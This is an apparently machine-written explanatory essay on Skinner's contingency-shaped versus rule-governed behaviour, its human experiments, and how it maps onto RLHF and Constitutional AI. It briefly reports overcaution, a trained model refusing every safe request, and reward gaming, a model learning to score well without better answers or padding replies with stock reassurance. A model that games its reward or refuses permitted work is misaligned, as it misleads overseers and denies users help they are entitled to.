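# Contingency-shaped and rule-governed behaviour: Skinner's distinction and the training of language models

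## What Skinner meant by contingency-shaped and rule-governed behaviour

The psychologist B. F. Skinner distinguished behaviour shaped and strengthened by its own past consequences from behaviour that follows a verbal rule describing those consequences. In one of his examples, a blacksmith learns to work the bellows from what each stroke does to the coals, and settles on full strokes with a quick opening and a slow, steady closing. His apprentice can learn a verse instead: "Up high, down low, / Up quick, down slow". If the apprentice recites it as he pumps, he can do the job properly without seeing the fire. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), Skinner called the smith's behaviour contingency-shaped and the apprentice's rule-governed.

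The terms come from the study of people and animals. They bear on artificial intelligence because developers train language models partly by rewarding answers and partly with written principles, and the two methods look at first sight like Skinner's two kinds of behaviour. Skinner never made that comparison, but behaviour analysts and writers on AI have since made parts of it. How far it holds depends on what he meant by each term.

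### Reinforcement and the three-part contingency

Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more likely in similar circumstances. In the classic demonstration, which predates Skinner, Edward Thorndike shut a hungry cat in a box with a latch. The cat eventually turned the latch, got out and reached some food, and on later trials it turned the latch sooner and sooner. Skinner simplified the arrangement by giving a rat a lever that produced food at once and counting the presses. The rate of pressing rose, often abruptly.

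In one early experiment, a lever press produced food only while a light was on. A light like this is a discriminative stimulus, which comes to evoke a response because that response has been reinforced in its presence. It makes the press more likely but does not force it in the way that a tap below the knee forces a kick. The light, the press and the food are the three terms of a contingency of reinforcement, the relation between an occasion, a response made on that occasion, and the consequence of the response. Skinner held that an account of behaviour is inadequate if it omits any of the three.

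The rat learns without any statement of the arrangement, but a person in its place could put it into words, either as an order ("Respond only when the light is on") or as a description of when food follows a press. Either statement would be a rule in Skinner's sense, meaning a stimulus, usually verbal, that specifies a contingency.

### Getting it right the first time

Consequences can build complicated behaviour in steps. Skinner once taught a rat to pull a chain, pick up the marble that this released, carry it across the cage and drop it into a tube standing two inches above the floor. He first reinforced any movement that rolled a marble over any edge of the floor. He then reinforced only movements that rolled it over one side, then over a short stretch of that side, then over the same stretch slightly raised, until the raised edge had become a tube.

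Much of what people do does not develop gradually like this. In a 2012 foreword to Skinner's book, David Palmer gives the example of driving to Boston. The driver reads a map or asks someone, and may arrive without a wrong turn, rather than wandering about and getting a little nearer on each trip. Nor does anyone reach a plumber by dialling numbers at random. Palmer remarks that if gradual shaping explained all behaviour, the process would be conspicuous and everyone would be a behaviourist. Behaviour that appears complete on its first occasion was a problem for Skinner's theory, which he had worked out largely on rats and pigeons, and he used rules to explain it. One person learns slowly from consequences and puts the result into words, and other people can then do the same thing at once.

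Skinner presented the idea in April 1965 at a symposium at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. He published it in 1966 in a paper on problem solving and reprinted the paper, with four added notes, as chapter 6 of the 1969 book.

In one example from Skinner's paper on problem solving, someone at a baggage claim has to find a friend's suitcase among a hundred on a moving display, with only a ticket number to go by. Checking cases at random will eventually work, but chalking each case after checking it is much faster because no case needs a second look. The chalk mark is a discriminative stimulus that the searcher has made for himself, and a second searcher can use it too. On Skinner's account, words can serve as marks in the same way and are especially convenient. "Red apples are sweet", for example, marks red apples. Proverbs, grammar books, statutes and scientific laws serve a similar purpose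 on a larger scale. Skinner observed that the formula for the distance a body falls in a given time governs the people who correctly predict where falling bodies will be, not the bodies themselves.

### The system, the rule and two kinds of behaviour

In his second note, Skinner listed four things that discussions of learning tend to confuse with one another. He illustrated them with the example of a city, and they also apply to the forge.

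| | The city | The forge |
|---|---|---|
| A system that arranges consequences | The streets, which bring a walker to a given place if he makes certain turns | The bellows and the coals |
| Behaviour that the system shapes | A resident finding his way after long practice | The smith pumping by the look of the fire |
| A rule derived from the system | A map with a route marked on it | The verse |
| Behaviour that the rule evokes | A visitor following the map | The apprentice pumping to the verse |

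Skinner thought that the resident's and the visitor's behaviour is probably never identical, even when they walk the same streets to the same station. The map describes the city incompletely, so the visitor's walk lacks whatever the map leaves out, and he also has to stop to consult it. Different motives usually control their behaviour as well. The resident learned his route because it got him to the station, while the visitor may be doing as someone told him. Because different variables control the two performances, Skinner expected a new influence, such as a drug, to affect them differently even when they look the same.

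Skinner argued that contingencies exist before anyone formulates a rule, and that behaviour shaped by them does not show knowledge of the rule. He thought people were wrong to suppose that a resident must have a map in his head because a visitor has a map. Edward Tolman, a psychologist who studied rats in mazes, had proposed a "cognitive map" of this sort. Skinner blamed the error on the fact that streets and maps are solid and durable, while behaviour is not. He thought that saying a child who learns to talk has constructed a grammar was as misleading as saying a dog that catches a ball has constructed part of mechanics.

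Ullin Place, a philosopher and psychologist sympathetic to Skinner, thought that readers had taken this claim to be more extreme than it was. In *What Went Wrong?*, Place (1988) points out that Skinner did not deny that people's beliefs about their situation control much of what they do, but redescribed this as rule-governed behaviour. Skinner differed from other psychologists in insisting that there is also behaviour in which verbal formulations play no part. Place finds such behaviour in animals, in children who cannot yet talk, and in the practised skills of adults, including speech.

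A person can derive a rule by behaving under a contingency and describing what worked, or by examining the apparatus to see how it operates. Skinner thought that when the two rules conflict, the one derived from inspection generally prevails. One of his reasons was that practice can make coincidental features of a performance permanent.

### Why anyone follows a rule

A rule is an object in the environment, such as ink on paper or a sound in the air. Skinner argued that it works as a discriminative stimulus and, like the rat's light, is effective only as part of a set of contingencies. People act on advice because acting on similar words has been reinforced in the past. Skinner rejected the idea that people follow rules because it is in their nature.

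In Skinner's account, a rule can fix the form of a response, such as which way to turn or how fast to close the bellows, but the probability of the response depends on the reinforcement for following rules. Both kinds of behaviour therefore depend on consequences, but on different ones. The state of the fire maintains the smith's pumping. An apprentice who cannot see the fire needs some other reinforcement to keep pumping, and Skinner read the verse's closing line ("And that's the way to blow") as a little social approval.

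Skinner distinguished advice from commands by the source of these consequences. "Go west, young man" is advice if the benefits of the West will reinforce going there, and those benefits might have shaped the same behaviour without the words. It is a command if it comes from an official whose job is to relocate people and who will make life unpleasant for those who stay. Skinner noted that governments do not rely on the natural advantages of obeying the law. A warning that cigarettes cause lung cancer is weak because the cancer comes too late to shape anyone's smoking, so the warning needs support from consequences that people arrange, such as shame or legal penalties. A machine that pumps a bellows needs neither natural nor arranged consequences to motivate it, and Skinner put computers in the same class.

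Schlinger points out in *Conditioning the Behavior of the Listener* that this account leaves out how certain sentences change what a listener will do later, apart from anything they prompt immediately. Skinner had described this effect in his 1957 book *Verbal Behavior* but did not return to it when he wrote about rules in the 1960s. The omission matters for ordinary instructions. A driver who hears that a bridge is closed does nothing at that moment, but takes a different road an hour later when the bridge comes into view. A light that evokes a lever press while it is shining seems a poor model for this delayed effect.

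### The outfielder and the ship's commander

Skinner illustrated the distinction with two people who have to get underneath a falling object: a baseball outfielder catching a fly ball and the commander of a ship recovering a satellite as it returns from orbit. Both respond to the object's position, direction and speed, and both allow for gravity and friction. But past catches and misses have shaped the outfielder's running almost entirely, while the commander follows rules that he or others have derived from the available information. Skinner added that a commander who had recovered enough satellites might begin to depart from the rules.

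He offered no measurements for this. The whole chapter uses principles from the animal laboratory to interpret familiar facts. Elsewhere in the book, he defended this practice by comparing it to the work of geophysicists, who explain the earth's unseen core with laws that physicists established on the surface.

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) later tested the outfielder example in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*. They asked 18 people who rated themselves above average at ball games how they would know whether to run forwards or backwards for a ball thrown from 20 metres away. The researchers argue that catchers use the angle of their gaze. If the ball is going to reach the catcher's eyes, his gaze tilts upwards throughout the flight, more and more slowly. If his gaze starts to drop, the ball will land in front of him; if the upward tilt speeds up, the ball will go over his head. Only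 one participant mentioned this angle, a physics graduate student who tried to work the problem out from first principles and still got its use wrong. Some of the others credited "experience". The rest said they judged by the highest point of the ball's flight, which cannot be right, since fielders set off in the correct direction before the ball gets there. In a further experiment, many people could not pick out the correct description of their gaze just after making a catch.

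This is good evidence for the narrow form of Skinner's claim. Some of these people had a false rule but were still good at catching. Their training involved some words (adults tell children to keep an eye on the ball), but no sentence they could produce was guiding the run.

What does guide the outfielder's movements is a separate and unsettled question. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that a player behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations, with something equivalent to the calculation going on below awareness. *Embodied Heuristics* contrasts this with a simple strategy based on the angle of gaze. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, compared the possibilities in virtual reality, where they could make gravity 10% stronger or weaker than on Earth. They analysed how 11 people moved to meet a virtual football launched from 40 metres away. The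 paths and timing matched a model that predicts the landing point by combining what the eye sees with built-in values for Earth's gravity and the size of the ball. Strategies that use visual angles alone predict different paths. If that result holds up, a history of reinforcement does not fully explain the outfielder's behaviour, and Skinner was too quick to dismiss inner processes. But the outfielder would still not be following a rule as the commander does, because a prediction that no one can state and no one has written down is not a rule in Skinner's sense.

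### Passing from one kind to the other

The same person can move between the two kinds of behaviour without appearing to change. Skinner described a man who for years does his work promptly because he has learnt the maxim that procrastination is the thief of time. Eventually he notices the relief of not having yesterday's work to do, and he goes on working promptly because of that direct consequence. When he now repeats the maxim, he is both reciting it from memory and reporting a fact. Skinner called this change "discovering the truth" of a rule. An actor changes in a similar way when he starts from memorised lines and then comes under the influence of the other players' reactions.

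Imitation is harder to classify. Verplanck, in *The Egg Revealed*, accepts the distinction but complains that Skinner described contingency-shaped behaviour inadequately and seems to have left imitation out of it, although people often imitate when they solve problems. Skinner's notes do mention imitation, but as rule-governed behaviour. He wrote that a model to copy is "a fragmentary rule" because it specifies the form of the response. This stretches the meaning of "rule" a good deal, since a golf coach's swing shows a pupil what movement to make but not what will follow from it.

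### What each kind is good for

The last note begins with a scientist at a billiard table, who could play by feel after long experience or could measure the masses and angles and calculate every shot. Skinner regarded both as knowledge, but only a scientist playing by feel senses that the shot itself is right. One who calculates senses only that the calculations are correct.

Rules are most useful where consequences are too rare or too delayed to shape behaviour. Most drivers fasten their seat belts because they follow a rule derived from many other people's accidents, not because a belt has saved them in a serious one. Skinner's example of delay was smoking. *Follow, Flex, and Flout*, a recent discussion of rule-following and health, uses the same example, observing that the benefits of quitting are probably too remote for direct consequences to sustain the effort against the immediate pull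 of a cigarette. Rules can also correct for coincidences. A hungry pigeon that receives food every twenty seconds, whatever it does, will develop a fixed ritual, because the food strengthens whatever the bird happened to be doing. A rule based on many instances can counteract such a coincidence, although Skinner doubted that it would ever abolish superstition.

Shaping captures details that rules omit. A rule covers the essentials, and the behaviour it evokes is often simpler and less varied than behaviour shaped by the contingencies themselves. Skinner gave the example of an old family doctor who had become a skilled diagnostician over decades of cases but could not always tell younger men what he was responding to. "Contingencies contain reasons which rules can never specify," he wrote. He also thought that the penalties that make people obey rules tend to make the resulting behaviour cold,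 but that behaviour shaped by personal and social experience had usually been just as scheming or brutal as calculated behaviour.

Skinner praised rules only where contingencies are stable. He warned that when the contingencies change and the rules do not, the rules "may be troublesome rather than helpful". He mentioned this only in a parenthesis, but it became a main subject of later experiments on rule-following. For example, if a new fuel burns better with short strokes of the bellows, the smith will see the fire sink and change his pumping, but the apprentice, who has his back to the coals, will keep following the verse.

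## How rules change people's response to consequences

An apprentice who keeps pumping the bellows to the verse after the fuel has changed is acting on words he heard some time ago. Behaviour analysts agree that words can affect what people do some time after they hear them, but disagree about how.

### What a rule does to the listener

Skinner's view that a rule is a discriminative stimulus fits badly with delayed effects, such as that of the news about the closed bridge. In 1987 Schlinger and Elbert Blakely proposed instead that a rule is a statement that changes what other stimuli do. Because of the news, the sight of the bridge evokes a turn, which it did not do before. They called such statements function-altering. Their definition also makes rules easier to compare with reinforcement, which also changes what stimuli do, as it did with the rat's light.

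Another psychologist, Daniel Cerutti, explained the delay within Skinner's framework in 1989. In what he called instructed discrimination, an instruction combines things the listener has already learned separately. Ruiz Méndez (2024), in *Toward a Procedure to Study Rule-Governed Choice*, gives the example "When you hear the bell ring, open the door." The listener already recognises a bell and opens doors on request. The instruction joins the two, so that the bell later prompts the listener to open the door.

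These accounts predict the same behaviour for the bell and the bridge, so the dispute is largely about classification, but it does affect when to look for a rule's influence. If a rule works like the rat's light, its effect should show when someone hears or reads it. If it alters other stimuli, the effect may appear only when the listener meets the things it mentions, perhaps days later and without anyone repeating the rule.

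### Pliance, tracking and augmenting

A listener must have some reason to act on what people tell him. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Robert Zettle and Steven Hayes sorted rule-following by what maintains it. They called it pliance when someone follows a rule because other people have rewarded obedience, and tracking when someone follows a rule because such rules have matched how the world works.

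*Follow, Flex, and Flout* gives the example of a patient whose doctor tells him to eat less sugar. He may comply to please the doctor, which is pliance, or because he finds that his energy no longer crashes in the afternoon, which is tracking. His meals look the same either way until the next appointment is months off, because only pliance depends on someone checking. The distinction resembles Skinner's between commands and advice, but it classifies the listener's behaviour rather than the speaker's words, which matters because a patient can take advice as an order.

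Zettle and Hayes's third term, augmenting, covers statements that change how much a consequence matters. Thinking "preparing balanced meals is how I take care of the people I love" makes a person value the effects of balanced meals more, which strengthens his other reasons for cooking them, even though he has learned nothing new about what those effects are. Other augmenting statements can lead a listener to value something he didn't value before.

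Ruiz, García-Martín and colleagues (2020), in *Development and initial validation of the Generalized Tracking Questionnaire*, use the distinction between pliance and tracking to explain why people keep following rules that no longer work. Children learn pliance first. An adult with a strong history of pliance, or one in a laboratory where the point seems to be to follow instructions, may keep pressing a key because the experimenter would be disappointed if he stopped. Someone who is tracking should notice sooner that pressing the key no longer brings a reward.

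This is plausible but hard to test, because what maintains a person's rule-following depends on their past. Ruiz and colleagues concede that experimenters find it very difficult to produce either kind on demand. According to *Follow, Flex, and Flout*, an earlier systematic review could not establish that the three terms refer to distinct kinds of behaviour. Tracking also doesn't guarantee good results, since people can track a false rule, such as "a nutritious diet does not include fat".

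### When following a rule costs something

If people follow rules because doing so has had good consequences, they should stop following a rule when the consequences become bad enough. Mark Galizio tested this in 1979 with people who had to respond often enough to avoid losing money. Accurate instructions for each condition quickly produced the right pattern of responses. Galizio then made the instructions false. People kept following them when this lost them no money, but stopped when it did. He took this as support for Skinner's view that consequences maintain rule-following as they maintain other behaviour.

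Ruiz Méndez extended the question to conflicting rules. He gave eight students two rules, such as "When the circle is red, press the left chest" and "When the circle is blue, press the right chest", and let them practise each one separately. Following one rule earned a point about every ten seconds, and following the other earned a point about once a minute. When he showed both colours together, so that the students could not obey both rules, they favoured the one that had earned points more often.

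The result fits the idea that people choose between rules based on the points each has earned them in the past. But in a second experiment, people who learned the task by trial and error, without rules, showed the same preference. The points associated with each colour may therefore have been enough to produce the preference, and the rules may have done little except speed up the practice.

Catania, Matthews and Shimoff (1982), in *Instructed Versus Shaped Human Verbal Behavior*, studied what happens when consequences shape people's words. Students pressed two buttons for points. One button gave points after an unpredictable number of presses, so pressing fast earned more. The other gave points for the first press after an unpredictable time, so pressing fast gained little. From time to time, the students stopped to write down their guesses about how to earn points with each button.

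The experimenters gave some students extra points for guesses that came closer and closer to a chosen statement, such as "press slowly", and told others what to write. When the experimenters succeeded in shaping a guess, the student's pressing followed it, even if this meant pressing slowly on the button where pressing fast earned more points. When students wrote what they had been told to write, their pressing only sometimes matched the words.

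The same sentence may or may not control a person's behaviour, depending on how the person came to say it. This complicates Skinner's distinction, because the students' pressing was rule-governed but other consequences had shaped the rule. The pressing counts as rule-governed because it followed a verbal rule even when the buttons' own consequences favoured pressing differently.

### What counts as insensitivity

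Animals and children too young to talk usually adjust when an experimenter changes what earns food. Adults in similar experiments often carry on as before. Researchers suspected that the adults were following rules, either the experimenter's or their own. Researchers call it rule-based insensitivity when someone keeps following a rule that no longer fits the changed consequences.

Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986), in *Rule-Governed Behavior and Sensitivity to Changing Consequences of Responding*, studied how rules affect people's response to changing consequences. In their task, button presses moved a light through a matrix. The task alternated between periods when every 18th press moved the light and periods when a press moved it only if at least six seconds had passed since the last press. Some people were told to press rapidly, some to press slowly, and some that each speed would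 work at times. A fourth group received almost no guidance.

An instruction about how fast to press affects how often the light moves. Someone who presses three times a second moves the light every six seconds under the first arrangement but never under the second. Because he never pauses, he never finds out that pausing works. Someone who presses once every seven seconds moves the light with every press under the second arrangement, but needs more than two minutes to move it once under the first.

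This is the basis of an important objection to the word "insensitivity". A person cannot respond to a consequence he has not experienced. If a rule keeps him away from the new consequences, as the instruction to press rapidly does, his persistence does not show that the rule has weakened their effect on him. Galizio's results are consistent with this objection, since his participants abandoned false instructions when they began to lose money.

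Lack of contact explains some cases of insensitivity, but not the one found in a related 1986 experiment by Hayes, Brownstein and two other colleagues. They gave 55 students the same two arrangements and then stopped paying for presses of any kind, a change the students would encounter however they pressed. Among the students who had been pressing at the right speed under each arrangement, those who had found the speeds for themselves adjusted when the payments ended, but those who had been instructed to use them did not. This is one of the few direct demonstrations of Skinner's expectation that two performances that look the same would react differently to a new influence.

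In *The rule-based insensitivity effect*, Kissi, Harte and colleagues (2020) reviewed how well the effect holds up across the literature. They searched 1,464 records and found 21 studies of adults that met their criteria. In a typical study, a screen showed a sample such as TTT above three other strings, TT%, T%% and %%%. Participants first earned points for choosing the string most like the sample, and later, without warning, for choosing the one least like it. Some received an accurate instruction at the start, and others worked by trial and error.

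Only 11 of the studies had an uninstructed comparison group. In all 11, the instructed people were slower to give up the old behaviour. Six studies, with 377 participants in total, reported enough statistics to combine. The average difference was 0.76 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.12), which is a fairly large effect in psychology.

Kissi and colleagues still call the evidence preliminary, with good reason. None of the 11 studies checked whether the uninstructed people had made up their own rules. Adults commonly do, so the studies may have compared instructed rules with self-made ones rather than with direct experience. All 11 studies found the effect, which also suggests that journals may have left negative results unpublished. The reviewers' scoring favoured finding the effect as well, because a few responses in line with the old rule counted as following it, while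 adapting to the new arrangement meant responding in line with it every time.

The review left out 41 articles because they had fewer than ten people in a group, even though small groups are normal in a tradition that studies individuals closely. The reviewers found only one relevant study on the popular idea that rigid rule-following is worse in people with psychological problems, and it could not settle the question because it had no uninstructed group.

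People may persist in a punished response for several reasons. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (2021), 135 people chose between two responses that earned points. One response then began to produce a spaceship one time in five, and its attack took away a fifth of the player's points. The group as a whole moved to the safe response. The people who did not had experienced the attacks but, according to the paper, had not learned which response caused them.

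Pliance suggests another explanation. A student who keeps following the experimenter's instruction after it stops earning him points may be responding to the experimenter's approval, in which case he is insensitive to the points but not to consequences in general. Kissi and colleagues cite earlier work in which insensitivity was less likely when the experimenter was out of the room, and also when the task's own consequences outweighed those of obeying.

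Lyons and Zettle (2025), in *The Role of Dispositional Rule-Following and Metaphors About Psychological Flexibility*, tried to predict who would adapt. Their 105 students had 20 minutes to earn points by clicking a button. Every ten or so clicks lost them a point, while a click after a pause of at least 15 seconds earned five. The experimenter left the room to reduce pliance (following rules because of social consequences). Before the task, each student read one of three passages. One told of a houseplant that suffers because its owner keeps watering it, a story hinting that doing less may achieve more. The other two were unrelated to the task.

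The passage about the plant made no difference on its own. But the students most likely to slow down and start gaining points were those who read it and scored high on a questionnaire about tracking, with items such as "I make decisions based on my experience and not what others say". Those who read it and scored low on both tracking and pliance were the least likely to. Only 35 students read the passage, and 12 of them did not pick out its message afterwards, so the finding needs repeating. If it holds, a hint about the right rule helps mainly those who already check rules against results.

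### How a false tip survives the evidence

In many of these experiments, it is hard to know exactly which consequences a person noticed. Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009), in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, used a task that gave feedback after every choice. People chose between symbols that were rewarded with different probabilities, and were falsely told that a particular symbol was the most or least likely to be rewarded. They kept choosing in line with what they had been told, although their own results contradicted it.

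Doll and colleagues considered two explanations. Either the tip distorts what people learn from each result, or people learn the true odds but the tip overrides this knowledge when they choose. The model that best fitted their data was of the first type. In this model, people give too much weight to results that agree with the tip and too little to results that disagree, which is a form of confirmation bias.

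The model starts from a standard account of learning by reward. The learner keeps an estimate *V* of each symbol's value and corrects it after each result *r*, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

new *V* = *V* + *α* × (*r* − *V*)

The learning rate *α* determines how much one result changes the estimate, and it may differ between wins and losses. For the symbol named in the tip, the instruction multiplies the rate after wins and divides it after losses.

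An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this can do. Suppose that a symbol pays 30% of the time and that the learner's normal rate is 0.1. A tip in the symbol's favour triples the rate after wins, to 0.3, and halves it after losses, to 0.05. Starting from an estimate of 0.5, one win raises the estimate to 0.65, while one loss lowers it only to 0.475. The estimate stops drifting when the average upward push equals the average downward push:

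0.3 × 0.3 × (1 − *V*) = 0.7 × 0.05 × *V*

This gives *V* = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.035) = 0.72. With equal learning rates for wins and losses, the estimate would have settled at the true figure, 0.30. The learner has seen the symbol lose on seven trials out of ten, yet he values it slightly above another symbol that wins 70% of the time, which he correctly values at 0.70. More trials will not correct the error, because the estimate settles at 0.72.

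Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and analysed the choices of 103 people. Each person was falsely told that one of the poorer symbols had the best chance of being correct, then chose between paired symbols 240 times. By their estimates, converted into percentages, a typical participant picked the better symbol about 43% of the time in the pair with the tip, and about 66% of the time in another pair with the same odds and no tip. In a later test without feedback, participants strongly preferred the recommended symbol to another with the same low odds of being correct.

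However, the participants still learned from the evidence, and their choices in the pair with the tip improved from each block of trials to the next. They seemed insensitive because they learned slowly, which may also be true in many experiments that stop after an hour.

Tardiff and colleagues also found that a different model fitted their data better. In it, people learn the symbol's value in the ordinary way, and the tip adds a fixed bonus to that value whenever they choose. In the invented example, the learner would correctly value the poor symbol at 0.30, and a bonus of 0.42 would bring it to the same 0.72. After a penalty for complexity, this model scored best on both the learning trials and the later test. The model that came closest to it in describing the typical participant during the learning trials also placed the bias in choice.

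In both experiments, a false tip could outlast contrary results, but the experiments support different explanations of what the person has learned by the end. An experimenter could separate these explanations by retracting the tip halfway through. If the tip works as a bonus, people already know the true odds and should switch to the better symbol almost at once. If it has distorted their learning, they hold a false estimate and should switch more slowly, as repeated losses correct it.

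## Does the distinction fit reward training and constitution training?

In the experiments with false tips, a sentence and a series of rewards both acted on the same person's choices. Developers of language models also use written principles and rewards, so one could argue that Skinner's distinction applies to models. Training by reward changes a model's behaviour through consequences, which would make that behaviour contingency-shaped. Training with a constitution, a written statement of principles, puts the model's behaviour under the control of words, which would make it rule-governed. If both claims are true, some of what psychologists have found about people who follow rules may also apply to models.

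Most published support for the fit concerns reward training. Harvard's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models*, an explainer on work at the university's Kempner Institute, presents Skinner's experiments as a precursor to a technique now used on language models. A 2025 blog post from ABAI, an international association of behaviour analysts, argues that AI systems learn from consequences in a way modelled on animals. The post also warns that the parallel may not be strict, and calls for experiments starting with the simple reward schedules used on laboratory animals. Contributors to AI forums have matched the terms one by one, for example by treating the prompt as a discriminative stimulus.

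The premise that a constitution makes a model's behaviour rule-governed is an inference from Skinner's definitions, and none of these writers claims it. It is the weaker of the two premises.

### How a model learns from a reward

The best-known form of reward training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can respond to questions. Next, they collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they generate answers with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

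Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, give an example of a request that can be followed through every method in this section: a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Suppose that one answer recommends an app for the job and another declines because this would invade the neighbour's privacy. A rater prefers the refusal. The reward model learns from such choices by minimising a loss:

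loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

Here *x* is the request, *y*₁ the answer the rater preferred, *y*₂ the other answer, and *r* the score. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a rater would prefer *y*₁. If the refusal scores 2 and the app scores 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss, so it raises the score of the answer the rater preferred relative to the other.

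The last step adjusts the language model to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*))

*π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to request *x*, and *π*₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability before this step began. The average of the logarithm, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and *β* sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Developers want this penalty because, as Lambert notes, the score is at best a proxy for what they want, and a model can learn to score well without giving better answers.

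Suppose only two answers are possible, the model initially refuses 20% of the time, and refusing scores one point more. The best trade-off multiplies the odds of refusing by e^(1/*β*). If *β* is 0.5, the odds rise from 1:4 to about 1.85:1, and the model refuses 65% of the time. An answer that starts with zero probability would stay at zero whatever its score. Skinner made a similar point about animals when he said that a rat must press the lever at least once "for other reasons" before food can strengthen pressing.

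### Is the score a reinforcement?

In reward training, the request, the answer and the score are the three terms of a contingency, and a high score makes similar answers more probable when similar requests come up, which satisfies Skinner's definition. A separate program uses the score to change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, whereas a rat receives its food directly. But Skinner defined reinforcement by its effect on behaviour, so this difference alone does not invalidate the comparison.

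The absence of deprivation in model training is harder to reconcile with Skinner's distinction. Food strengthens lever pressing in a hungry rat, and the rat slows down when it has had enough. Skinner wrote that contingency-shaped behaviour varies with the deprivation that makes its reinforcers effective, which gives an experimenter one way to tell it from rule-following. A smith who pumps the bellows to heat iron stops when he has none to heat, but an apprentice who has been told to pump may carry on because his master is watching. A model can't be deprived of reward or sated with it, so this test has no counterpart in model training.

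A smith also keeps learning as long as he works. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it, and the consequences of its answers don't change those parameters until the developers train it again. The model can still respond to what a user writes during a conversation. But if the world changes, a released model can persist in an outdated habit, like the apprentice with his back to the coals, even if reward shaped everything it does. That persistence is therefore no evidence that it is following a rule.

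Skinner's clearest cases of shaping were rats and pigeons, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast quantity of text, including laws, manuals and advice, before anyone rewards it. In one of Lambert's examples, a model at this early stage completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then rambles through fragments of web pages. A different model, after further training, gives the name and the president's dates in office and stops. Reward training refines abilities that the model largely has already. In this respect, the model is closer to the adult volunteers in the insensitivity experiments, who may have been following their own rules when nobody had instructed them.

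Rewards are often based on rules as well. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had raters use OpenAI's written guidelines to score answers from 1 to 7, with 7 for a perfect refusal of a request that the model should refuse. The first model they trained on these ratings refused every safe request in their tests. The guidelines called for answers to safe requests, but only the raters had the guidelines. The model learned from the consequences of its answers, and the ratings contained too few examples of a needless refusal getting a low score.

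### Who follows the constitution?

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic developed Constitutional AI to train models without human ratings of harmfulness. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which recommended an app when asked for help hacking into someone else's wifi. They then gave it a written instruction to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and another to rewrite the answer to remove it. The new answer called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers repeated this process four times for each of 182,831 requests, using one of 16 principles chosen at random each time. They then trained another model on the requests and the rewritten answers, leaving out the instructions and the criticisms.

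The principles therefore guided the model that did the rewriting, while the new model learned to reproduce the results. This is closer to imitation than to either of Skinner's main cases. Skinner did describe an example to be copied as a fragmentary rule, but here the example is no longer present when a user makes a request.

In the second stage, the new model produced two answers to each request. A separate model chose between them according to a principle, such as to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". These 182,831 choices, along with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, were the training data for a reward model. The rest of the procedure was the same as in RLHF.

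By Skinner's definitions, the judge is the rule-follower in this stage, because it is given the principle when it chooses. The model in training gets only a score, like a child whose parents correct her speech from a grammar book she has never opened. So the best-known method of training with a constitution ends by shaping behaviour through consequences, and the premise that it produces rule-governed behaviour does not hold for this final stage.

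The effects of overtraining that Bai and colleagues observed fit this reading. Their models began to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to harmful requests. Such a phrase can spread because it scores well, whether or not any principle requires it. The researchers then reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, and the behaviour seemed to improve. The new wording could affect the trained model only through the answers and choices that other models produced from it.

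The model's answers may fit a principle, but this does not show that the principle produced them, just as a resident's route through a city does not show that he has a map in his head. The model may still have worked out the principles for itself, since it had plenty of text about harm and politeness to draw on and could probably state them if asked.

### More detailed rules for the judge

Mu and colleagues thought that principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" left the judge too much discretion. They broke OpenAI's policy into statements that a grading model could mark true or false, such as that an answer contains a short apology, or that it criticises the user. Their total reward for an answer *c* to a prompt *p* is

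*R*(*p*, *c*) = *R*₀(*p*, *c*) + Σ *wᵢφᵢ*(*p*, *c*)

*R*₀ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness. Each *φᵢ* is a number derived from the grader's judgements, such as the probability that one of the statements is true, and *wᵢ* is its weight. The researchers chose the weights so that ideal answers would outscore flawed ones, and flawed ones would outscore forbidden ones. If the wifi request counts as a request for criminal advice under the policy, the ideal answer is a brief apology and a refusal. The Constitutional AI answer, which strongly advised against hacking, would probably lose points for being judgemental.

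The researchers compared three models, with team members judging the answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it weights needless refusals and unsafe answers equally. Someone who cared mainly about safety would choose the model trained on human ratings. The rules required less human labelling, though, since the grader needed only 518 labelled answers.

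Another experiment by Mu and colleagues is more relevant to the comparison with Skinner. They kept the size of the trained model the same and varied the size of the grader. The smallest grader marked the statements correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%. With larger graders, the trained model made fewer needless refusals, although its own capacity to understand a rule had not changed. It improved because the larger graders applied the rules better, which improved the consequences it was trained on.

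### Putting the rule where the model can use it

Other methods do give the words to the model whose behaviour is in question. The simplest is a system prompt, a text that a developer places before the conversation. If it tells the model not to help people break into networks, the model has that sentence available when it receives the wifi request, as the visitor has the map at a corner. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, but earlier training has made the model likely to act on instructions, which is close to Skinner's explanation of why people take advice.

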